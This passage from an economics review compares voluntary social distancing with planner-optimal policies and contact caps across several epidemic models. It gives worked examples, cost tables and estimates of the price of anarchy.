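| R0 of 6.4 and a longer infectious period | $17,772 | $15,406 | $2,366 | 1.15 |

The loss is much smaller in the last three rows because the planner no longer prevents the first wave. Holding the reproduction number at 1 until a cure arrives would cost more than free choice in all three cases. Counting only lost contact, that cost is still about $8,300 per person if infection is half as costly, and it rises to about $15,800 if the expected wait is twice as long and $20,200 if R0 is 6.4. The planner therefore lets many people catch the disease, which brings the planned outcome closer to that of free choice.

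All these figures are averages over the possible dates of a cure. If no cure ever arrives, about as many people die under the planner's policy as under free choice, and the planner's restrictions reduce welfare far more than voluntary precautions do. The planner's policy is therefore better on average but could leave people worse off than free choice.

Farboodi and colleagues extend the model to people who care about those they infect. If people give the private loss of anyone they infect the same weight as their own, they follow exactly the path that the planner would choose for selfish people. The $4,565 loss therefore arises because people ignore the harm they do to others, rather than because they misunderstand the epidemic.

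### The cost of one more infection

Bethune and Korinek (2020), in *Covid-19 Infection Externalities*, measure the cost of one additional infection instead of comparing total costs. In their main model, everyone knows whether they are susceptible, infected or recovered. R0 is 2.5, the illness lasts three weeks on average, and no cure arrives. When hospitals have room, an infection causes a loss of expected life worth about $50,000. This loss rises with the number of patients and is 40% higher when 1% of the population is infected.

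At that point, an extra infection costs the person who catches it about $80,000 and society about $286,000. As in Cho's model, infected people live normally while susceptible people protect themselves. Susceptible people cut activity that requires physical contact to 65% of normal when 1% of the population is infected and to 25% when 5% is infected. This slows the epidemic but does not end it. After nearly two years, about half the population has recovered, 0.5% is still infected and economic output is 5% below normal.

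The planner, like Cho's, isolates the infected almost completely and lets nearly everyone else carry on. Output falls by only 0.5% and almost recovers within six weeks, by which time the disease is close to eradication.

Bethune and Korinek then suppose that the planner cannot tell who is infected and must choose one level of activity for everybody. The planner still eradicates the disease, by cutting everyone's physical activity to about 25% of normal and letting it return to 75% over 11 weeks. Output first falls by 17%, then recovers to 5% below normal after 13 weeks. The social cost of an extra infection doubles to $576,000 (the abstract gives $586,000) because each new case now requires restrictions on everybody.

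The social cost of an infection therefore depends on how society responds as well as on the disease. The same is true of the benefit of a vaccination. When 1% of the population is infected and nobody is immune, Bethune and Korinek find:

| Response to the epidemic | Benefit to society of one vaccination |
|---|---|
| Free choice | $430,000 |
| Planner restricts everybody | $24,000 |
| Planner isolates the infected | $40 |

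Under free choice, the vaccinated person would gain only $26,000 of the $430,000. When the planner isolates the infected, the benefit of vaccination is tiny because almost nobody would catch the disease even without a vaccine.

The ratio of social to private cost is a poor guide to the total loss. In another simulation, Bethune and Korinek count only the economic cost of illness, which is 88% lower than their main estimate, and the ratio rises from about 3.5 to almost 6. People take fewer precautions against a milder disease, so each case infects more people, and over 70% eventually catch it, compared with about half in the main simulation. But each infection does much less harm, so the higher ratio doesn't mean a larger total loss.

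#### When people can catch the disease again

In the SIS model, people become susceptible again as soon as they recover, so the population never becomes immune. With the same disease, Bethune and Korinek find that free choice leads to a permanent epidemic with about 20% of the population infected at any time. In this steady state,

share infected = 1 − 1/(R0 × activity of susceptible people).

With an R0 of 2.5 and 20% of people infected, susceptible people must be keeping their physical activity at half of normal. They do so indefinitely, and many still catch the disease repeatedly. The planner reduces contact enough to eradicate the disease, which permanently ends both the infections and the need to limit activity. The welfare loss from free choice is therefore much larger here than in a model where the epidemic ends on its own.

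Bethune and Korinek also consider a very mild disease, comparable to the common cold, which is not always worth eradicating. Free choice leaves about 60% of people infected, which is what the formula gives when everyone lives normally. The planner eradicates the disease if fewer than about 16% are infected at the start. Above that share, the losses from eradication would outweigh the benefits, and the planner accepts a permanent level of infection only slightly below the one under free choice.

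### When the epidemic must end in herd immunity

The loss is smaller when the planner can neither wait for a cure nor eradicate the disease. In Elie and colleagues' main simulation, R0 is 2, the infectious period is ten days and an infection costs 300 units. Reducing contact to a fraction x of normal costs 1/x − 1 units a day, so halving contact costs 1 unit a day and cutting it to a quarter, the lowest level allowed, costs 3.

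Elie and colleagues also look at a restricted choice in which contact must be normal except during a single period, when it is 70% of normal. Individuals or the planner then decide only when that period starts and ends. This gives five outcomes:

| | Cost per person | Length of reduced contact |
|---|---|---|
| No response | About 240 | None |
| Free choice | 211.33 | 96 days |
| Free choice, one period at 70% | 210.78 | 81 days |
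| Planner, one period at 70% | About 204 | 111 days |
| Planner, any contact rate | 200.25 | 151 days |

The total loss under free choice is 11 units larger than under the planner, a difference of about 5% of the free-choice total. Compared with nobody reacting, free choice achieves about 72% of the planner's reduction in loss. About 62% of people catch the disease under free choice, 55% under the planner and 80% if nobody reacts. At least half must catch it in any case. Infections account for about 165 of the planner's 200 units and lost contact for about 35. That is only slightly more lost contact than the 32 units under free choice, so the planner's advantage comes mainly from timing.

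Individuals start reducing their contacts earlier than the planner would want and return to normal too soon, because they react to their own risk, which is highest around the peak. The planner cares more about the later stage, when reducing contacts can keep total infections from going far above the herd immunity threshold.

The total cost under the restricted planner's policy is about 2% higher than under the full optimum, so a single well-timed period of reduced contact provides almost two thirds of the gain from replacing free choice with the full optimum. The total cost under free choice is also slightly lower when people have only the restricted options, because the restriction changes other people's behaviour and so lowers both the peak and the total number of infections. No individual could benefit from having fewer options if everybody else behaved as before.

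#### Six scenarios from New Zealand

Plank and colleagues compare free choice with a planner's choice for two values of R0 and three costs of infection. Every scenario uses their New Zealand estimates for the daily cost of reduced activity, 46(1 − a) + 36(1 − a)² dollars per person.

Their equilibrium condition implies that people reduce their activity only when

k × β × (chance of never catching the disease) × I > 46,

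where k is the cost of an infection. The left side is the expected loss from a little more activity, and 46 is the value of that activity. If R0 is 1.5 and an infection costs $2,000, people would need to see 18% of the population infected before reacting. But even with no reaction, infections peak at 6.3%, so nobody reacts. At $6,000 the threshold is 6.1%, and people react only slightly at the very top of the wave.

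It is possible to work out limits on the total cost in each scenario. Free choice can't cost more than no response. A self-interested person could always live normally, and their risk would be no higher than in an epidemic where nobody held back. The planner can't get below the cost of infecting just enough people to reach the herd immunity threshold. The scenarios then look like this, in New Zealand dollars per person:

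| R0 | Cost of an infection | Who reduces activity | Cost with no response | Lowest conceivable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2,000 | Planner only | $1,170 | $670 |
| 1.5 | $6,000 | Planner; individuals barely | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| 1.5 | $12,000 | Both | $6,990 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $2,000 | Neither | $1,880 | $1,330 |
| 3 | $6,000 | Both | $5,640 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $12,000 | Both | $11,290 | $8,000 |

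The price of anarchy in this model therefore can't exceed about 1.75 when R0 is 1.5, or 1.41 when R0 is 3. The true values are lower because reducing contact also adds to the planner's total cost. In the fourth scenario there is no loss. In the other five, individuals reduce their activity less than the planner does and the total cost is higher, though only slightly when the cost per infection is low.

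The gap also shrinks when people can react to their own health status, because those who have recovered return to normal life and no longer lose welfare from reduced activity. In some cases the total welfare loss is even slightly smaller than under the planner, because the planner has to restrict everyone equally, including people who are already immune.

Part of this improvement comes from Plank and colleagues' assumption that infected people stay as cautious as susceptible people until they recover, although they have no selfish reason to. Plank and colleagues argue that many would not know they were infected, some would be too ill to go out and others would want to protect those around them. They also assume that everybody knows when they have recovered. They regard this version as probably too optimistic and the main version, in which recovered people keep restricting themselves, as probably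 too pessimistic.

A planner with more options can do better than any of these outcomes. New Zealand's elimination strategy used border controls to keep the virus out and local restrictions to end the outbreaks that got through. With an R0 of 3, Plank and colleagues' cost formula gives about $6.80 per person per day for the border controls and $4.70 for the local restrictions, or $6,900 per person over 600 days. If an infection costs $12,000, every response that ends in herd immunity, including free choice, costs at least $8,000 per person. Free choice is then at least $1,100 per person worse than elimination, provided a fully effective vaccine arrives within 600 days. In most of the cases Plank and colleagues examine, elimination or a similar strategy becomes the cheapest option once an infection costs more than about $8,500.

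### Losses on a network

In the models above, people meet at random in a very large population. In Bouveret and Mandel's model, the disease instead spreads along a fixed network, and each person can pay to make their own connections less contagious. Nobody recovers, so everyone eventually catches the disease, and people try to avoid it until some target date, such as the arrival of a treatment.

Bouveret and Mandel derive an upper bound on the price of anarchy and show that, in the worst cases, inefficiency can grow in proportion to the number of people. This can happen because making one connection safer may protect many people outside it, and only the planner takes all their benefits into account.

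Suppose making one connection safe costs 10 and would save each of 1,000 people a loss of 9. Nobody will pay 10 to avoid losing 9, so the population loses 9,000. The planner would pay 10 and prevent the whole loss. The price of anarchy is 9,000/10, or 900, and with 2,000 people it would be 1,800.

This example is extreme because one connection protects everybody. In the models with random meetings, people who stay at home receive a large part of the benefit themselves. In the one-period game, for instance, the planner counts exactly twice the risk that a private person counts, whatever the population size. Bouveret and Mandel's result is therefore the worst case on a network, not an estimate of the loss in a typical epidemic.

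Bouveret and Mandel also prove that reducing all interactions uniformly satisfies conditions for optimality on a wide range of networks. They see this as justifying the social distancing rules of the Covid-19 pandemic. One might have expected a planner to do much better by targeting particular connections, which would require knowing in detail who meets whom.

Governments can impose a uniform reduction at home, but no authority can impose one across countries. Bouveret and Mandel consider a second-best policy that lets each participant pay for safer connections anywhere in the network. A country could then subsidise disease control abroad when this also protected its own people. Bouveret and Mandel call the ratio of welfare with and without such payments the "price of autarky", and derive conditions under which the payments make some participants better off and none worse off.

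Amini and Minca (2020), in *Epidemic Spreading and Equilibrium Social Distancing in Heterogeneous Networks*, let people differ in their number of contacts, their type (such as age) and how much they would lose from serious illness. Each person chooses a level of activity once, for the whole outbreak. Under certain conditions, the game has exactly one equilibrium in the limit of a large network.

In a simpler version, the only choices are complete isolation and normal life. A person with d contacts isolates if their loss from serious illness is greater than

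π / (κ × [1 − (x + (1 − x)e^(−β))^d]).

π is the value of normal social life during the outbreak and κ is the chance that an infection leads to death or serious illness. x is the chance that a contact never becomes infected, and e^(−β) is the chance of escaping infection from a contact who does. The term in square brackets is therefore the person's chance of catching the disease. With ten contacts, an x of 0.9 and an even chance of infection from each infected contact, it is 40%. If 1% of infections lead to serious illness, people isolate only if they value avoiding it at more than about 250 times π.

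Amini and Minca prove that voluntary distancing always gives a lower average utility than the social optimum when everyone has the same number of contacts and the network is otherwise random. This holds however strongly the death rate depends on the number of people infected. Somebody who is indifferent between isolating and going out would lose nothing by isolating and would make everyone who still goes out a little safer, so total utility would rise if slightly more people isolated.

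Despite the paper's title, this result does not cover networks in which people have different numbers of contacts. It also depends on everybody making a single choice for the whole outbreak. In longer epidemics, voluntary behaviour can be too cautious mainly because people can benefit later from immunity that others acquire today, and the model leaves this benefit out.

### Why the results differ

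A planner who can wait for a cure or eradicate the disease may avoid most infections. In Farboodi and colleagues' main simulation, the planner reduces the health cost by 92% compared with free choice. Elie and colleagues' planner can reduce total infections only from 62% towards 50%, so even a perfect policy could not save much. The rest of the difference in their results has several causes, but the papers differ in too many assumptions to measure each cause separately.

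One of these causes is how much infection lowers welfare relative to control. One infection per person lowers welfare as much as holding infections level from the outset for about 1,470 days in Farboodi and colleagues' main simulation and 300 days in Elie and colleagues'. The equivalent is only 77 days in the scenario where neither individuals nor Plank and colleagues' planner reduce activity. When control lowers welfare this much relative to infection, a planner can improve little on free choice.

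The size of the loss also depends on a model's assumptions about meetings. Farboodi and colleagues' model includes the static externality described earlier, in which people who stay at home make outings safer for others, while Elie and colleagues' model does not.

The planner's information can determine whether a longer illness raises or lowers the price of anarchy. In Cho's model, the price of anarchy rises when people take longer to recover, because the planner can isolate infected people and leave the rest alone, and because a longer illness is worse for those who catch it. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, it falls when people are infectious for longer. Their planner must restrict everyone who has not recovered, and a longer infectious period, which also raises R0 in their simulation, makes such broad restrictions too burdensome.

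Because the papers use different measures and different planners, their results don't form a single scale:

| Model | Measure | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farboodi and colleagues | Expected cost per person | Planner who cannot tell who is infected; cure expected in 1.5 years | $12,652 under free choice, $8,087 at the optimum |
| Bethune and Korinek, with lasting immunity | Cost of one more infection | Planner who can isolate the infected | $80,000 to the individual, $286,000 to society |
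| Bethune and Korinek, with hidden health status | Cost of one more infection | Planner who must restrict everybody equally | $576,000 to society |
| Bethune and Korinek, without immunity | Long-run share infected | Planner who can isolate the infected | About 20% under free choice, eradication at the optimum |
| Elie and colleagues | Cost per person | Planner who can vary contact freely | 211.33 under free choice, 200.25 at the optimum |
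| Elie and colleagues, restricted planner | Cost per person | Planner who can vary contact freely | About 2% above the optimum |
| Plank and colleagues | Cost per person | Planner who sets one activity level for everybody | No loss if R0 is 3 and an infection costs NZ$2,000; some loss in the other five scenarios |
| Bouveret and Mandel | Price of anarchy in the worst case | Highest total welfare on the network | Can grow in proportion to the number of people |
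| Amini and Minca | Average utility | Best choice of who isolates, with equal numbers of contacts | Always lower under free choice |

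## What does a cap change when people still choose beneath it?

A cap reduces the contact of people who want more than it allows and has no direct effect on those who already want less. But everyone's risk depends on how much contact other people have, so the cap also changes how much contact these more cautious people want.

The cap only narrows the range people choose from. The outcome is still a Nash equilibrium and satisfies the same two conditions that Elie and colleagues set out for free choice.

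In the one-period game, everybody wanted the same amount of contact, so a cap restricted either everyone or no one. Suppose instead that half the population is robust and half is vulnerable, and that infection is four times as harmful to the vulnerable. A robust person's cost is (1 − a)² + aA and a vulnerable person's is (1 − a)² + 4aA, where A is the average contact of the whole population. Their best replies are 1 − A/2 and 1 − 2A, which gives these equilibria:

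| Cap | Contact, robust | Contact, vulnerable | Cost, robust | Cost, vulnerable | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.395 | 0.988 | 0.691 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.388 | 0.978 | 0.683 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.960 | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.438 | 0.938 | 0.688 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 0.910 | 0.705 |

None of these caps restricts the vulnerable, but their contact rises as the cap tightens because going out becomes safer for them. With a cap of 0.6, robust people give up 0.18 of their normal contact. This would lower average contact by 0.09 if the vulnerable did not respond, but they go out more, so the average falls by only 0.04.

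Their response makes the cap look less effective if we count only infections. The vulnerable even catch the disease more often than before, which raises their expected loss from infection from 0.20 to 0.32. They are still better off, because their loss from reduced contact falls from 0.79 to 0.64.

The two groups also prefer different caps. Robust people are best off at a cap of 0.7, where giving up a little contact makes contact with everyone else safer for them too. Vulnerable people do better with each lower cap in the table. Average cost is lowest at a cap of about 0.63.

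### Three age groups and a rule with three numbers

A cap also changes how many people are infected and immune later in an epidemic. Bremaud and colleagues model this in a population that is one quarter young, one half adult and one quarter retired. In a normal week, a young person has 200 contacts, half of them at school. An adult has 175, including 75 at work. A retired person has 100, split equally between the household and the wider community. R0 is 2.9, an infection lasts just under six days on average, and 1% of each age group is infected at the start. The simulation covers 40 weeks with no vaccine.

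Nine in ten infected people develop symptoms and stay at home to protect others. The remaining tenth do not know they are infected, so they behave like susceptible people and cause all the new infections.

People choose a willingness to have contact, n, separately for each setting. Normal life is 1, and reducing n costs (1/n)^m − 1 per week. Bremaud and colleagues set m at 1 in the community, 2 in schools and workplaces and 3 in households, since people find it hardest to avoid their own families. Without a cap, the best choice in each setting is

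n = (m / (L × E))^(1/(m + 1)).

L is the person's private loss from becoming infected now. E is the rate at which they would catch the disease in that setting if they lived normally, given how many of the people they meet are infected and how willing those people are to meet. If the formula gives more than the cap allows, the person does best by choosing the cap, because they become worse off the further they move from the value they would prefer. If it gives less than the lowest level the model allows, they choose that lowest level for the same reason.

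The formula shows how someone below the cap responds when the cap makes other people safer. If E falls by half and L stays the same, their willingness for contact rises by 41% in the community and 19% at home, provided they were not already at the floor. Their risk then falls by 29% in the community and 41% at home, instead of by half. They take the rest of the benefit as extra contact, much as the vulnerable do in the one-period example.

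A cap also changes L, which is the welfare lost to an infection minus the welfare a susceptible person still expects to lose over the rest of the epidemic. If the cap makes that person more likely to escape the disease altogether, they have more to lose by catching it now and so more reason to be cautious. A long, strict cap could have the opposite effect, because in this model people lose welfare from reduced contact only until they are infected. A susceptible person who faces many weeks of restrictions therefore has less to lose from infection.

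People's caution also depends on how soon they expect the epidemic to end. Bremaud, Giraud and Ullmo (2025), in *Mean-field game approach to epidemic propagation on networks*, simulate voluntary behaviour without a cap and find that people make the most effort slightly after infections peak. Early on, avoiding infection would take a long period of effort, which, with the paper's parameters, is worse for them than catching the disease. Once herd immunity is near, a fairly short effort may be enough to avoid infection for good. By the same reasoning, a cap that delays herd immunity could give people less reason to be cautious early on.

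#### How the cap works

The cap in Bremaud and colleagues' age-structured model resembles a partial lockdown. It starts when infections pass one level and ends when they fall below another, lower level. If the two levels were the same, the lockdown could switch on and off repeatedly as infections moved around that level. The third number is the intensity, σ, which determines the limit in each setting:

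limit = 1 − σ × (1 − floor).

With σ at 0 there is no restriction. With σ at 1 people have no choice, because the limit equals the floor. Bremaud and colleagues compare the best combination of the three numbers with one they call naive, which has a σ of 0.8:

| Setting | Floor | Limit when σ is 0.35 (best cap) | Limit when σ is 0.8 (naive cap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Workplaces | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
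| Community | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Households | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

A meeting takes two willing people, so contacts fall by more than these figures suggest. If everybody at work is at the limit, contacts there fall to 52% of normal under the best cap and 13% under the naive one.

The people in the model know the rule in advance. Their behaviour determines when infections cross the two levels, and the lockdown dates in turn affect their behaviour. This feedback can make the calculation cycle without converging, so Bremaud and colleagues hold the lockdown dates fixed for several steps to let behaviour settle, then recalculate the dates.

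### How close the best cap comes to the optimum

Bremaud and colleagues set the total cost at the social optimum to 100 and express the other outcomes on the same scale:

| Outcome | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Social optimum | 100 |
| Best cap | Between the optimum and free choice, quite close to the optimum |
| Free choice | About 120 |
| Naive cap | Higher than under free choice |
| No response | 266 |

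Free choice already achieves 88% of the saving that the planner could make compared with no response, so a cap can save at most another 20 units.

The best cap starts when 12% of the population is infected, two or three weeks into the epidemic, and ends in about the fourteenth week, when only 0.04% is infected, too few for infections to surge again. It slows the epidemic while immunity builds up but does not stop the disease from spreading. The model's contact rates imply that each case would still infect about 1.7 others if everybody kept exactly to the limits and nobody was immune.

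The planner can choose a separate path of contact for every age group in every setting, yet a cap defined by three numbers recovers much of the difference. One reason is that most of the planner's detail concerns retired people, who already have strong reasons to protect themselves. The cap doesn't need to single them out, because they stay below it most of the time anyway. It mainly restricts young people and adults, whose own risk gives them too little reason to limit their contact.

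The rule's timing is also roughly right. At the optimum, people start to reduce their contacts after about two weeks, close to when infections reach 12%. The rule, the optimum and free choice all end in herd immunity, with about 40% of the population never infected. The remaining gains are a lower peak and fewer infections among the retired.

The cap still falls short of the optimum because it restricts all four settings equally and then ends all at once, so more retired people catch the disease. The planner instead asks everybody to cut contact sharply around the peak in households and the community, where retired people get infected. Restrictions in schools and workplaces are milder, so the disease continues to spread among people at little risk. Once enough of them are immune, everyone can return to normal.

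Bremaud and colleagues consider the capped equilibrium a good practical compromise, since the optimum would be hard to impose. But the cap may reduce welfare more than their figures suggest. In their model, reduced contact stops lowering people's welfare once they are infected, so those who have recovered lose nothing while the lockdown continues. This is reasonable if the government exempts them, which might be feasible when nine in ten know they have been ill. If the lockdown applies to everyone, the model understates the loss, particularly in the later weeks, when more than half the population has had the disease.

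### A cap that is too strict and too short

The naive cap starts earlier, when 6% of the population is infected, and ends when infections fall to 1%. With σ at 0.8, the contact rates imply that each case infects about 0.6 others if everybody is at the limit. A rough calculation that treats the population as a single group suggests infections would then fall from 6% to 1% in a little over three weeks.

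About 85% of people would still be susceptible at that point. If everyone went back to normal life, each case would infect about 2.5 others. Voluntary caution slows the rebound but doesn't prevent a second wave, and the rule brings the lockdown back if infections pass 6% again. In a model where only herd immunity can end the epidemic, the first lockdown has achieved very little. Bremaud and colleagues describe strong measures at low levels of infection as essentially useless in this setting.

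The strict cap is also a much greater burden on people while it lasts. The cost formula implies that an adult at the limit in all three of their settings loses nearly six times as much each week as under the best cap.

The intensity of restrictions, σ, affects total cost more than either threshold does. As σ rises from 0, total cost falls from 120 to a minimum at a σ between 0.3 and 0.4, then rises again. Above 0.5, the restrictions are too strong for every pair of thresholds Bremaud and colleagues tried, especially when the lockdown starts early and ends late. As σ approaches 1, the cost exceeds the 266 incurred with no response, because lockdowns and rebounds alternate before the population can reach herd immunity.

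A lockdown set to start at an infection level much above 12% might never begin, because infections under free choice peak at around 15%. Ending the lockdown while infections are too high lets the epidemic surge again, but waiting until they are too low makes people give up contact for no benefit. Since infections fall by roughly the same proportion each week, every tenfold reduction in the threshold for ending the lockdown extends it by about the same number of weeks.

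The best values apply only to this simulation, which Bremaud and colleagues present as a proof of concept. The best intensity depends mainly on how harmful infection is compared with lost contact, and they say this is one of the harder quantities to estimate.

### Who gains and who loses

If everybody in this model caught the disease, retired people would bear about 83% of the harm from infection, adults about 17% and young people less than 1%. Even at the social optimum, retired people account for more of the total cost than adults do, although there are only half as many of them.

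Retired people therefore gain from the best cap because other people have less contact. The cap seldom affects retired people's own choices. Young people and adults, who together make up three quarters of the population, are both better off under free choice, where they make no effort for anyone else's benefit. The cap with the lowest average cost thus makes most people worse off, and they would have reason to vote against it if they considered only themselves.

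The naive cap keeps infections low, so retired people's welfare loss stays fairly low too, while young people and adults lose a great deal of contact. When nobody responds to the disease, the extra welfare loss falls almost entirely on the retired. Two bad policies can therefore harm very different groups, and a government that watched only illness among the elderly could mistake the naive cap for a success.

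Young people have little reason of their own to obey the best cap, but in the model they obey it anyway, and enforcement costs nothing. *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement* (Phelan and Toda, 2021) instead models a planner who can enforce social distancing only imperfectly. Some infected people in that model are undiagnosed and must infer their own health status.

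A government could also use incentives instead of limiting what people may do. *Optimal Incentives to Mitigate Epidemics*, by Aurell, Carmona and colleagues, models a regulator who uses incentives to influence the Nash equilibrium among people who choose how intensely to interact. Unlike a cap, incentives can directly affect people whose contact is already below the limit. A payment for staying at home could also compensate young people for contact they give up to protect others.

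### When infections stay low

The best cap comes close to the optimum partly because much of the reduction in contact comes from people's own caution. People are cautious only when there are enough infections to worry about. If the planner aims to keep infections very low, people have almost no reason to hold back, so nearly all of the reduction has to come from the restrictions.

In Bremaud and colleagues' simulations, this happens when the epidemic has an early end date, such as the arrival of a vaccine. If the epidemic ends within about 20 weeks, the planner does best to contain the disease by keeping the reproduction number at 1, however harmful an infection is. Between about 20 and 80 weeks, the best strategy may be containment, eradication or herd immunity, depending on how harmful infection is. After about 80 weeks, containment takes too much effort because people have to keep it up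 at the same level throughout, so the best strategy is either eradication or herd immunity.

Under containment and eradication, the optimum is very far from what people would choose, even with moderate limits on contact. Authorities would need much more coercion or willing cooperation than they need to guide a population towards herd immunity. But containment is easier to manage in one respect, because a government can adjust the limit week by week according to whether infections are rising, without predicting the whole epidemic.

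Even the herd immunity case may require more guidance than "free choice" suggests. Bremaud and colleagues imagine that a central authority, rather than ordinary people, would calculate people's best response to an epidemic and tell them what is in their own interest. People would follow this advice if they trusted the authority enough.

### When people choose all or nothing

In the models so far, people below the cap adjust their contact gradually. Kordonis and colleagues find that people may instead choose either the least or the most contact they can have. In their model, people decide each week how much to go out, between the minimum they need to live and the maximum the government allows. They don't know whether they are susceptible, infected or recovered, but they know the probability of each.

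The best choice in any week is either the minimum or the cap. Enjoyment rises in proportion to contact, but the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−x), where x is a person's total exposure over the whole period. The first unit of exposure adds 63 percentage points to that chance and the second adds only 23, because the person may already have caught the disease. So if some extra contact is worth the risk, more is too, up to the cap. In Bremaud and colleagues' model, by contrast, people lose little from the first cuts in contact and a lot from later ones, which makes a moderate level attractive.

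Which extreme a person chooses depends on the value of an outing that week divided by the density of infected people in public places. Each person has their own threshold for this ratio and goes out as much as the cap allows only when the ratio is above it. A tighter cap makes outings less enjoyable, because there is less company, but also safer, because infected people go out less too. With the numbers in Kordonis and colleagues' simulations, company makes up only a small part of an outing's value, so the effect on safety probably matters more.

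#### Identical people who behave differently

People who are equally vulnerable and equally fond of company can behave differently in equilibrium. If they all went up to the cap, infections could be so common that each would do better at the minimum, but if they all stayed at the minimum, going out could be so safe that each would do better at the cap. When both are true, some people choose the cap and the rest choose the minimum, in proportions that make the two choices equally good.

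A simplified one-week version of the game shows the effect of a cap. Suppose the minimum contact is 0.2, each unit of contact is worth 0.6, and each unit also brings an expected loss from infection equal to the population's average contact. People are then indifferent between the minimum and the cap when average contact is 0.6. With a cap of 1, half choose the cap and half choose the minimum. If the government lowers the cap to 0.8, two thirds choose the cap, but average contact stays at 0.6 and nobody is better or worse off. Only a cap below 0.6 reduces average contact. With a cap of 0.3, everybody chooses the cap and has a net gain of 0.09 instead of zero.

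A cap can therefore determine how much contact many people have without reducing the population's total contact. Kordonis and colleagues' full simulations show a related pattern, with fewer people at the cap when it is looser.

Kordonis and colleagues prove that a more vulnerable person never has more contact in any week than an otherwise identical but less vulnerable person. Among identical people, someone who is more careful than another person in one week is never less careful than that person in another. The number of different patterns people follow is therefore at most one more than the number of weeks. Over 13 weeks, people follow at most 14 of the 8,192 possible combinations of weekly choices.

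In one example with identical people, Kordonis and colleagues set the minimum at 0.4 and the cap at 0.75. When infection does little harm, everybody stays at the cap throughout. When it does moderate harm, many drop to the minimum while infections are high. When it is very harmful, people cut contact sharply at the start, then settle at a level that keeps infections moderate. Towards the end of the period, people who have been less careful may be less likely to be infectious than more careful people, because the less careful have probably already recovered.

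#### Six levels of vulnerability

Kordonis and colleagues then vary the cap in a population with six levels of vulnerability. Half the people would lose 100 units from an infection. The other half is split equally into five groups, who would lose 200, 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 units. At the start, 0.5% of the population is infected, and the simulation lasts 13 weeks.

The average cost is lowest with a cap of 0.6. R0 is 2.4 at full contact, and transmission depends on the square of contact, so if everybody were at 0.6, each case would infect about 0.86 others. Infections would fall from the first day, and fewer than 3% of the population would catch the disease during the 13 weeks. Any cap below about 0.65 makes infections fall from the start, even if nobody is cautious. This is probably why the best cap is near that value, since a tighter one removes more contact but prevents few further infections.

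Bremaud and colleagues' best cap, by contrast, lets the epidemic continue. Their simulation runs for 40 weeks and has to end in herd immunity, so holding infections down early only postpones them. Kordonis and colleagues count only infections within 13 weeks and ignore any later risk to people who are still susceptible. A strict cap therefore looks much better in their model than it would if the disease could return afterwards.

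The least vulnerable half of the population always prefers a looser cap, the most vulnerable group prefers a tighter one, and those in between prefer intermediate caps. A small group has a large influence on the average because, if everybody caught the disease, the most vulnerable tenth would suffer about 48% of the total harm and the least vulnerable half about 7%.

Kordonis and colleagues also write that the number of infected people falls as the cap is loosened, but this is probably a slip. Caps below 0.65 stop infections from growing, while looser ones allow them to grow unless enough people choose to limit their contact. Looser caps also leave the most vulnerable worse off. Infection matters far more to them than contact, so they should be among the first to benefit if loosening the cap reduced infections.

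## When does a cap do worse than leaving people alone?

The best possible cap is never worse than free choice, because a planner can set the limit so high that it restricts nobody. A cap does harm when the planner picks the wrong level or dates, as with the naive cap in Bremaud and colleagues' model, or when the burden of enforcing it exceeds its benefit. Such mistakes are easy to make because the right cap depends on who is infected, when a vaccine will arrive and how long people will obey, and a government may know none of these.

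### One rule for the ill, the healthy and the immune

Governments usually apply restrictions to everybody, partly because they cannot tell who is infected or immune. *Economic considerations for social distancing and behavioral based policies during an epidemic* (Fenichel, 2013) examines how much this matters by comparing free choice with three planners. The first sets separate contact levels for susceptible, infected and recovered people. The second does the same but must allow everybody at least 3 contacts a day, compared with 5 in normal life. The third cannot tell people apart, so it sets one level for everybody, which can change from day to day.

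The disease resembles flu, with an R0 of about 2.5 and a nonfatal illness that lasts five and a half days on average. The table shows total utility over the first 150 days, as a percentage of what the first planner achieves. A day of illness takes away the utility of two normal days in the left-hand column and of six in the right-hand column.

| | Milder illness | More severe illness |
|---|---|---|
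| Separate levels | 100% | 100% |
| Separate levels, at least 3 contacts | 95.94% | 89.7% |
| One level for everybody | 93.78% | 83.9% |
| Free choice with full foresight | 93.83% | 83.6% |
| Free choice, looking 12 days ahead | 93.60% | 81.5% |

With the milder illness, people with full foresight do better on their own than under the best single contact level, but only by about two hours of normal life per person. With the more severe illness, the single level is better by about half a day. It is also better in every case Fenichel reports where people look only 12 days ahead. So uniform restrictions may achieve very little, but the comparison doesn't show that they are generally harmful. Telling people apart matters much more. With the milder illness, even the planner who must allow 3 contacts improves on free choice by about three normal days per person and cuts the share of people who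 catch the disease from 78% to 51%.

Free choice can do better than the planner here, as in some of Plank and colleagues' scenarios, because the planner sets a single contact level for everyone, which also restricts immune people. A cap is less rigid because susceptible people can still choose less contact than it allows. But it reduces recovered people's contact, which makes everyone else's contacts riskier in both Fenichel's and Vandenbroucke's models.

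Suppose that, out of 100 people, 50 are susceptible and have 2 contacts a day each, while 10 infected and 40 recovered people have 5 each. One contact in 7 is then with an infected person. A cap of 3 contacts a day for everybody lowers this only to about one in 8, whereas a cap that exempts recovered people lowers it to one in 11. Capping recovered people therefore reduces their contact and also removes more than half of the protection the cap would otherwise give.

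Exempting people who have recovered is difficult in practice because, as Fenichel notes, immunity is uncertain and health officials are unlikely to ask anyone to seek out more contact. The nearest workable policy Fenichel suggests is a public transport pass that comes with a flu vaccination. Fenichel's figures leave out administrative costs. When a uniform policy gains so little, even a small cost could make it worse than doing nothing.

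### When people are already too careful

Even a planner who knows no more than the public can find that people have too little contact at the start. In *A SIR Macro Model* (Rodríguez, 2020), nobody knows their own health status, and the planner must set one level of contact for everybody. R0 is 1.8, an infection lasts two weeks on average and 3% of infected people die. There is no vaccine and no limit on hospital capacity.

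Rodríguez's planner lets the disease spread freely until enough people are infected, then restricts contact while the population approaches herd immunity. Individuals reduce contact sooner, each hoping that others will become immune first, as in Garibaldi and colleagues' "rat race to shield". About 1.8% of the population die under free choice and 1.5% under the planner. These figures imply that about 60% and 50% catch the disease, both above the herd immunity threshold of 44%.

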